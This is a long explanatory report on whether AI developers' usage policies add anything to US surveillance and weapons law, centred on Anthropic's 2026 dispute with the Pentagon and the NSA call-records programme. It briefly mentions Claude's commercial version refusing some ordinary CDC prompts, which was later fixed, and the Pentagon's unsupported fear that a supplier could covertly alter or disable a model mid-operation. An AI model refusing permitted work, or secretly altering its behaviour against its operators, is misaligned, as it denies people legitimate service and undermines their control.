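# Do AI developers' usage policies add anything to surveillance and weapons law?

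## The rules that already bind governments, and what a usage policy is

AI developers publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers, including governments, may do with their models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order) demanded that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance and weapons law already binds armies and intelligence agencies, so the dispute raised the general question of whether a private restriction adds anything to that law.

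### Seven kinds of rule

The word "lawful" covers rules of very different strength. The Constitution and a Pentagon directive both bind a soldier, but a defence secretary can withdraw the directive with a signature and cannot change the Constitution. The table lists the kinds of rule at issue in disputes over military and intelligence uses of AI, with public ones first.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
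|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states together, by amendment; in practice also the Supreme Court, by reinterpretation | Courts, when someone who can show an injury sues or a defendant objects |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Courts, prosecutors, inspectors general and congressional committees |
| Executive order | The president alone | The executive branch itself |
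| Department directive | The head of the department or a deputy | The department's own commanders, lawyers and inspector general |
| Contract | Government and supplier together | Either side, by stopping work, ending the contract or suing |
| Usage policy | The developer alone | The developer, by warning the customer or cutting off access |
| Technical safeguard | Whoever controls the model and the computers it runs on | The software, at the moment of the request |

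The public rules range from the Constitution down to directives. The lower a rule ranks, the fewer people have to agree to change it, and the more its enforcement happens inside the government. Executive orders usually include a sentence denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court, which leaves the executive branch to police itself. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the Pentagon's demand, makes the same division, noting that the Pentagon can change its own policies at will but not the law.

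A contract term can be harder for an official to remove than a directive, because rewriting a contract requires the supplier's agreement. But the government can normally end a contract at its own convenience and buy elsewhere on different terms. A developer can change its usage policy without anyone else's agreement, and developers do so often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021.

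Technical safeguards, such as trained refusals or a classifier that blocks certain requests, don't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but they work only in the copy of the model that has them. Anthropic trains its general Claude models on a 79-page "constitution", under which Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic told *Time* it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. Abiri argues that the constraints that mattered in the 2026 dispute were contractual.

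### The main laws

The contract that the Pentagon signed in early 2026 with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists most of the public rules that matter for surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces the clause. The highest of these rules is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures and generally requires the government to get a judge's warrant before searching a home or listening to a private call. It binds the government but not private companies, and it gives much weaker protection to information that a person has exposed in public or given to a business.

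The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretapping and similar collection inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the collection that FISA does not, mostly abroad. Under the order, agencies may keep and share information about U.S. persons (chiefly citizens, lawful permanent residents and U.S. companies) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend or revoke the order without Congress's approval.

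The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress has allowed it in several situations, and the act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

The main rules on weapons are the law of armed conflict, which consists of treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions, and customs that states accept as binding. Commanders must direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive for the military gain. These duties apply to every weapon, with or without software, and states enforce them mostly by trying their own soldiers. Departmental rules rank below the treaties. One example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems, which can select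 and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Congress and successive presidents wrote most of these rules long before language models existed. During the dispute, Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* concluded that few laws limit what the government can do with AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. Both statements can be true, because Horowitz was speaking of policy, which the department writes for itself. Whether that policy is enough depends a good deal on how much one trusts the department to follow it.

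### What the general policies contain

A usage policy has the force of a contract, because customers accept it as a condition of using the service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited weapons development, and only they had extensive terms on surveillance and criminal justice. Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had neither, except for one Google clause on tracking people without their consent. The comparison covers whether a clause exists, not how strong it is, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have rewritten their terms since.

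Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, 2026, bars users from designing, producing or testing weapons and from developing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bars them from tracking a person without consent through location, biometrics, communications or associations, including by analyzing previously collected data. It gives facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes in this version as clarifications of existing rules.

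An army could hardly use Claude for much of its ordinary work under those terms, and Anthropic does not insist on them. Since 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has let the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjust the restrictions to suit the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The two restrictions at issue in 2026 were negotiated terms of this kind, and they were far narrower than those in the public policy.

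OpenAI achieves a similar result by a different method. Its general policy, in force since November 20, 2026, bars weapons "development, procurement, or use", real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling. It also bars any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use without the company's review and approval. (The November 2025 text that Davidson and colleagues quoted did not yet include law enforcement in that clause.) OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions case by case. Customers who receive one must still respect the principles that OpenAI introduced in July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which exclude mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment.

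Other developers' texts are shorter. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no weapons clause, though it bars content that facilitates violence. It prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. xAI's terms, which now appear under the name SpaceXSI (2026), bar biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons but not conventional ones, although a general clause forbids "critically harming" human life. They prohibit espionage and stalking but do not mention surveillance.

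Meta's terms for the Llama 4 models, reproduced in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, have the bluntest wording and ban all military, warfare and espionage uses. Yet Meta had already opened Llama to US national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, as TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* reported, while its published terms contained a similar ban. A strict general policy is therefore poor evidence of what a government may do with a model, since the developers with the strictest policies have also accommodated government customers.

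How a government obtains a model matters as much. OpenAI's terms prohibited military use in 2023, but according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, the Pentagon had access to the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI's policies did not apply because of Microsoft's licence. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban in 2024. Its changelog entry for January of that year mentions clearer wording and more service-specific guidance, but not military use.

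### How a private term can add to the law

Where a private term does apply, it can add to the law in four ways, most obviously by forbidding something the law allows. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's statement on the dispute that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A contract could ban mass analysis of those records. Such a ban would also invite the complaint that a company is making public policy. That complaint has much less force against a term that only repeats a statute.

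A contract can also hold the government to a rule that officials could otherwise change. If it copies the text of a Pentagon directive, the supplier can still insist on that text after the Pentagon rewrites the directive. A clause that only permits the government to use a model for any lawful purpose probably has no such effect, because the meaning of "lawful" changes with the law. OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean the law on the day of signing. Astral Codex Ten replied that contracts do not usually work this way, but also reported OpenAI's further argument that its contract explicitly refers to the Pentagon's policies.

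Sometimes the rule is adequate but nobody outside the government can enforce it. A contract then adds another enforcer, because a supplier can suspend a customer without first persuading a court. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for suspension once the company learned of a violation. The current one, as Rijo noticed, provides for it on suspicion, which is a low threshold, at least on paper. But a supplier has a financial reason not to suspend a paying customer, and it has less power when the model runs inside a government system that it cannot switch off.

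Finally, a private arrangement can make a breach visible. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its ordinary services. OpenAI's national security principles mention audit logs and misuse classifiers, which could serve government overseers as well as the company. But OpenAI also accepts in these principles that its own view "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, so the monitoring of commercial customers may not carry over to a classified network.

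### Four questions

Four questions bring out which of these effects, if any, a restriction has in a given case:

1. Does law already forbid the use?
2. Who can change that rule?
3. Who would discover a breach?
4. What does the private term add?

Suppose the commander of an Army base in the United States wants an AI model to compare gate-camera footage with driving-licence photographs and name the people who protest on the public road outside.

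The law forbids this only in part. The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to a face that anyone on the road can see. The Posse Comitatus Act would apply if soldiers arrested people for civilian offences, but it is less clear that it would if they only drew up a list. The Privacy Act of 1974 fits most closely because it bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include peaceful protest. The Act exempts records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity, and the commander would probably claim that guarding the gate is one.

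Only Congress can change the Privacy Act, but the Army's own lawyers decide, at least initially, how broadly to read the exception. A Pentagon directive that flatly banned naming peaceful protesters would be clearer than the statute, but the secretary could cancel it at any time.

The protesters would be unlikely to find out, because looking at a camera at a gate would not show them what software analyzes its footage. An inspector general might find out after a complaint from inside the base. The supplier might also find out if it ran the model on its own servers and kept logs, but it would probably see nothing if the model ran on a closed military network.

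What the private term adds then depends on its wording. Once the secretary has cancelled the directive, an any-lawful-use clause leaves the Privacy Act, with its disputed exception, as the only limit. A contract that copies out the directive's ban keeps the ban in force until the supplier agrees to drop it. Terms as strict as Anthropic's or OpenAI's general policy would prohibit the face matching however the Army's lawyers interpreted the exception, whereas SpaceXSI's general terms have no clause specifically on the subject. If nobody outside the base can see how the commander uses the model, even the strictest terms work only if the commander is willing to follow them.

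## Anthropic's two restrictions and the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon were a real version of the base commander's case, because the department ran Claude on closed systems that the company could not see into. The two sides fell out over two of those terms in early 2026, and the resulting lawsuits made much of their private negotiation public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. In it, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails, drafts and memos before ruling for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings stand for now.

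### Two years under the restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The appeals court's example of such warfare was Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for attack are satisfied and launching the strike.

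The government did not treat these restrictions as a security problem. A Pentagon counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Lin found no supply chain concern about Anthropic in Pentagon records from before March 2, 2026.

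The court record does include one instance of friction from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the fix. Government lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly as a reason for distrust. It is the clearest recorded case of Claude itself refusing a government user, and it probably had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

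### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two restrictions. Between December 4 and March 4 Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

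Amodei defended the two restrictions on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about U.S. persons than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. A better model could remove the reliability objection, but most of the surveillance objection would remain unless the law changed.

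The idea of exceptions also caused trouble. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy. The disagreement is partly about how to describe such exceptions. Allowing them by phone is more permissive than a flat ban, but a commander who needed one during an operation would still have to wait for the company's consent.

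In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He put the order under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The order made a term that Anthropic had disputed a requirement for all suppliers. Amodei replied on January 15 with a detailed set of proposed guardrails, and wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not on any wish to second-guess military operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

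Amodei called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January, and he gave an interview to the *New York Times* in February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

A question about one military operation worsened the dispute. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Lin calls this the "Operation Incident" and does not identify the operation. It was probably the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, since The Trumpet's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’* mentions reports that the US military used Claude there, although it also mentions Claude's use in Iran. The record does not show whether the executive was worried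 about legality, morality or Claude's competence. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company did not object to it.

Lin gave the incident little weight for these reasons. The appeals court majority gave it considerable weight because they thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic could not have switched the model off, but an officer planning an operation might reasonably want to know before it starts whether the supplier reads the contract differently.

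Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treats the supplier as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

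Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

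On March 2 Michael signed the memo that described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. The formal papers came on March 3. On the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two designations

Hegseth used two laws that let the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its computer systems to sabotage or spying. Differences in the laws' wording partly explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

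| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act passed after Congress raised concerns in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
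| Systems covered | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Court that hears a challenge | District court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result so far | Lin ruled the designation unlawful | The panel upheld it, 2–1 |

Both laws also require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic said throughout that it would not resist being dropped, so an ordinary decision to stop buying Claude was the obvious alternative. The government answered that such a decision would not cover Claude when it was supplied through another company's product.

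### What the restrictions could do

The two restrictions behind the dispute were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block a request or change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and any replacement must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before it is used.

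Suppose an analyst used Claude Gov to trace the movements of a million Americans through purchased phone records. The monitor might log a high score, but only the government could open the file. Anthropic would probably learn of this only if a whistleblower, a journalist or a partner company told it. It could then protest, sue or end the contract, but the copy already installed would keep working.

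A breach would therefore be easy to hide and hard to stop, but the restrictions still had some value. Most officials follow contracts their department has signed, and a written ban gives a government lawyer a reason to refuse a request or an uneasy analyst something to cite. Anthropic could also decline to supply its next model, a real loss to the customer because models go out of date within months. These checks work better against carelessness or ambiguity than against a secretary who has decided to break the rule secretly.

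The D.C. Circuit quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company's training makes Claude respect "individual privacy and political freedom". If Claude Gov kept enough of that training, it might refuse some kinds of surveillance that the contract could not prevent. How much it kept is uncertain, because Anthropic has not committed to training military models on its public constitution.

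The Pentagon's original case assumed that Anthropic had far more control than this. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle if it thought someone had crossed a red line. Government lawyers did not defend that claim at summary judgment. They argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery, and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage the Pentagon also suggests that it had no way to enforce its own terms there.

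### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and on March 26 Lin blocked the government's measures while the case went on. Her final ruling in August began with the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. To prove retaliation in her court, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

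Government lawyers argued that the dispute involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed because contract talks can raise questions of great public concern, including what limits to place on government use of AI. The lawyers did not dispute the measures' deterrent effect. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect.

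Lin relied on officials' own writing to assess the government's motive. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once Anthropic had shown this much, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same steps without the public criticism. Lin held that it had not proved this, partly because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and partly because Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

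The government has more freedom to penalise speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In those cases, courts weigh its interests as a manager against the speaker's rights, using a test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. Lin held that the test did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond dropping a supplier by shutting Anthropic out of the whole federal government and trying to make other companies boycott it. She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*, because nobody had explained how such broad measures would reduce the risk of a tampered model.

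Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Unless there is real urgency, the government must give a company notice and a chance to answer before branding it a security threat and barring it from competing for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have made a difference, because the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude.

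Lin's reading of section 3252 bears most directly on usage policies. Michael had written that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that states its conditions openly and offers to leave if the customer dislikes them. If mere distrust were enough, she reasoned, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the statute would have no effect.

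The procedure was faulty too. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his six identical letters. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

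However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. More importantly for usage policies, she did not hold that the Pentagon had to accept either restriction. She wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling lets it end its contracts by lawful means. On this reasoning, the government may not punish a supplier for defending its terms in public, but it may stop buying from that supplier.

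### The appeals court's ruling

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under section 4713, so Anthropic filed there separately on the same day. On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the ruling left Anthropic unable to win Pentagon contracts and defence contractors unable to use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could still buy it and contractors could use it elsewhere.

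The panel was visibly divided at the May 19 hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Lin later treated the same opacity as a reason to rule for Anthropic, because every supplier's model is opaque.

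Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it. The statute asks whether there is a risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate its function. The majority gave three facts in support of the Pentagon's conclusion that there was:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from doing certain things.
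- Those restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- The dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

A supplier acting in good faith can create the same uncertainty as a hostile one, and the majority held that this uncertainty was a national security risk of the kind the statute covers. But the majority relied on restrictions inside the model, while the dispute was about two restrictions that existed only as written terms. The CDC refusals, presumably one of the occasions the majority had in mind, came from a commercial product, not the version built for the Pentagon.

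The key phrase is "otherwise manipulate". On its own, "manipulate" can describe any deliberate shaping of how a product behaves, including safety training, but after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" it more naturally means another kind of hostile interference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements describe different threats.

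The majority rejected the constitutional claims more briefly, holding that it was enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone notice when there is an urgent national security interest, but Lin had seen no urgency in the case before her.

The two courts drew opposite First Amendment conclusions from nearly the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still signed a $200 million agreement with it. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay,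 and excluded Anthropic only when it finally refused the clause.

Timing cannot show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its public criticism, since Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. Michael's memo supports either reading, because it lists both Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its conduct in the press as things that raised the risk. The courts reached different results in large part because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while the appeals court majority required Anthropic to show that its speech was the cause. Lin was also reviewing the president's order and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over a contract term than the exclusion that the appeals court reviewed.

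Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion and therefore did not reach the First Amendment. In the Clearinghouse summary, she argues that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but this is probably a mistake, since that was the majority's view. Her remarks at the hearing are consistent with Reason's account. She called the decision "a spectacular overreach", and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her saying that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts to show it. If the definition requires malice, it is hard to apply to a supplier that announces its restrictions in advance.

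The majority counted technical safeguards as the risk, although they are the restrictions a customer cannot simply ignore. Under this reasoning, a developer that tries to make its restrictions effective by building refusals into a model, instead of only asking for them in a contract, gives the Pentagon better grounds to exclude it.

### The rehearing petition and the removal of Claude

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's main complaint, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, made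 a similar point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty other contractors now face.

The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

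It is unclear how far the Pentagon has got in removing Claude. In early March its chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which would have been by the start of September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its Anthropic contracts and began removing the products. But government lawyers told Lin during the summary judgment briefing that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. She also noted news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

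### The question neither court answered

Neither court decided whether the two restrictions go beyond the law. Lin didn't need to, because an openly stated contract term was not sabotage, whatever it contained. The appeals majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon considered the any-lawful-use clause essential and could not be sure how Claude would behave.

The government took both sides on whether the restrictions added anything to the law. A Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". A ban on something illegal and unwanted would not constrain the Pentagon. But in his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic for terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". If he was right, the restrictions would have stopped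 some lawful surveillance or some lawful weapon.

The two officials may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell's remark makes sense if the phrase covers only collection that the law forbids, but Anthropic was also worried about lawful collection, such as bulk purchases of location records. On weapons, Parnell described what the department wanted to do, which is a weaker assurance than a legal prohibition. Whether Anthropic's surveillance restriction duplicated the law depends on what the statutes allow and how the agencies working under them have interpreted "lawful".

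## The NSA's phone-records programme: when the meaning of "lawful" was secret

From 2001 to 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping agency, copied the call records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Government lawyers considered the programme lawful throughout, and from 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed. The public could not read their reasoning until 2013, and within two years a federal appeals court had rejected it. If the NSA had bought software in 2006 under a clause allowing any lawful use, the clause would have covered the programme while the reasoning was secret and for some time afterwards.

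### From presidential order to court order

A call record lists the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of a call, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, read the classified files and published the fullest account of how the NSA used these records. According to PCLOB (2014), certain phone companies had to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day, mostly of calls within the United States, and the NSA kept them for five years. The records did not include names, but the government had other ways to find out who owned a number.

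The programme began in October 2001, when President George W. Bush signed a classified authorisation letting the NSA collect phone and internet records in bulk without court approval. He cited the emergency created by the September 11 attacks and renewed the authorisation every month or two. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on what the law allows, claimed that his constitutional powers were enough to authorise it. The office re-examined the programme in 2003 and came to doubt parts of it, and many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet records in March 2004. Four months later, a surveillance-court judge issued a classified opinion approving a version of it under a different law.

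In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without warrants. The phone companies became worried about the call records they were supplying, which *USA Today* reporters were already investigating. The government therefore sought a court order that would compel the companies to cooperate. The order gave the programme a firmer legal basis, and the NSA went on receiving the same records without a break.

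The government chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 as the legal basis for collecting the call records. The section let the FBI ask the surveillance court to make a business hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress also required reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation". While members of Congress debated the section in public, government lawyers secretly worked out how to fit the call records under it.

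The lawyers filed their application in May. They argued that the calls of unknown terrorists were among billions of ordinary ones, and that analysts could find them only by tracing links through a large archive. They therefore considered the whole archive relevant, though they conceded that a substantial portion of it would have nothing to do with terrorists. They did not mention a separate law that barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. They also did not discuss that Section 215 provided for the FBI, not the NSA, to receive the records.

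Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order, and the court renewed its approval about every ninety days. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme until Judge Claire Eagan did so in the surveillance court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), twelve weeks after the programme leaked.

### Three steps from one suspect

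The court's orders limited what the NSA could do with the archive. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to have a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was associated with a terrorist group. The analyst could then see every number that had been in contact with the suspect's number, every number in contact with those, and a third round of contacts beyond them. The NSA called this contact chaining. PCLOB illustrated it by supposing that each number has 75 contacts that have not yet appeared in the chain:

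| Step | Calculation | Numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

The number of phone numbers reached at the third step grows with the cube of the contacts assumed per person, so it depends heavily on that assumption. With 40 new contacts each, a search would reach 64,000 numbers at that step. Real chains would grow more slowly than the example suggests, because people who know each other tend to call the same people.

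On the board's assumptions, the NSA's searches for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012 would have produced results involving more than 120 million numbers. Late that year the court let the NSA run the searches automatically and put the results in a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, without needing any suspicion about the number they searched for. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log these searches, although NSA rules may have.

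For years the court did not know how the NSA was applying its orders. A system called the alert list compared incoming records with nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000. Justice Department lawyers learned of the problem after an NSA briefing in January 2009 and told the court. The NSA explained that it had thought the orders' restrictions on access to "archived" data did not cover records still on their way into the archive.

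Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". He made the NSA get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, but let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital to national security. The NSA's director told him that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. PCLOB saw no evidence of bad faith in this or any other breach.

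### What officials meant by "collect"

The government's definitions of ordinary words also affected what the public heard. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no.

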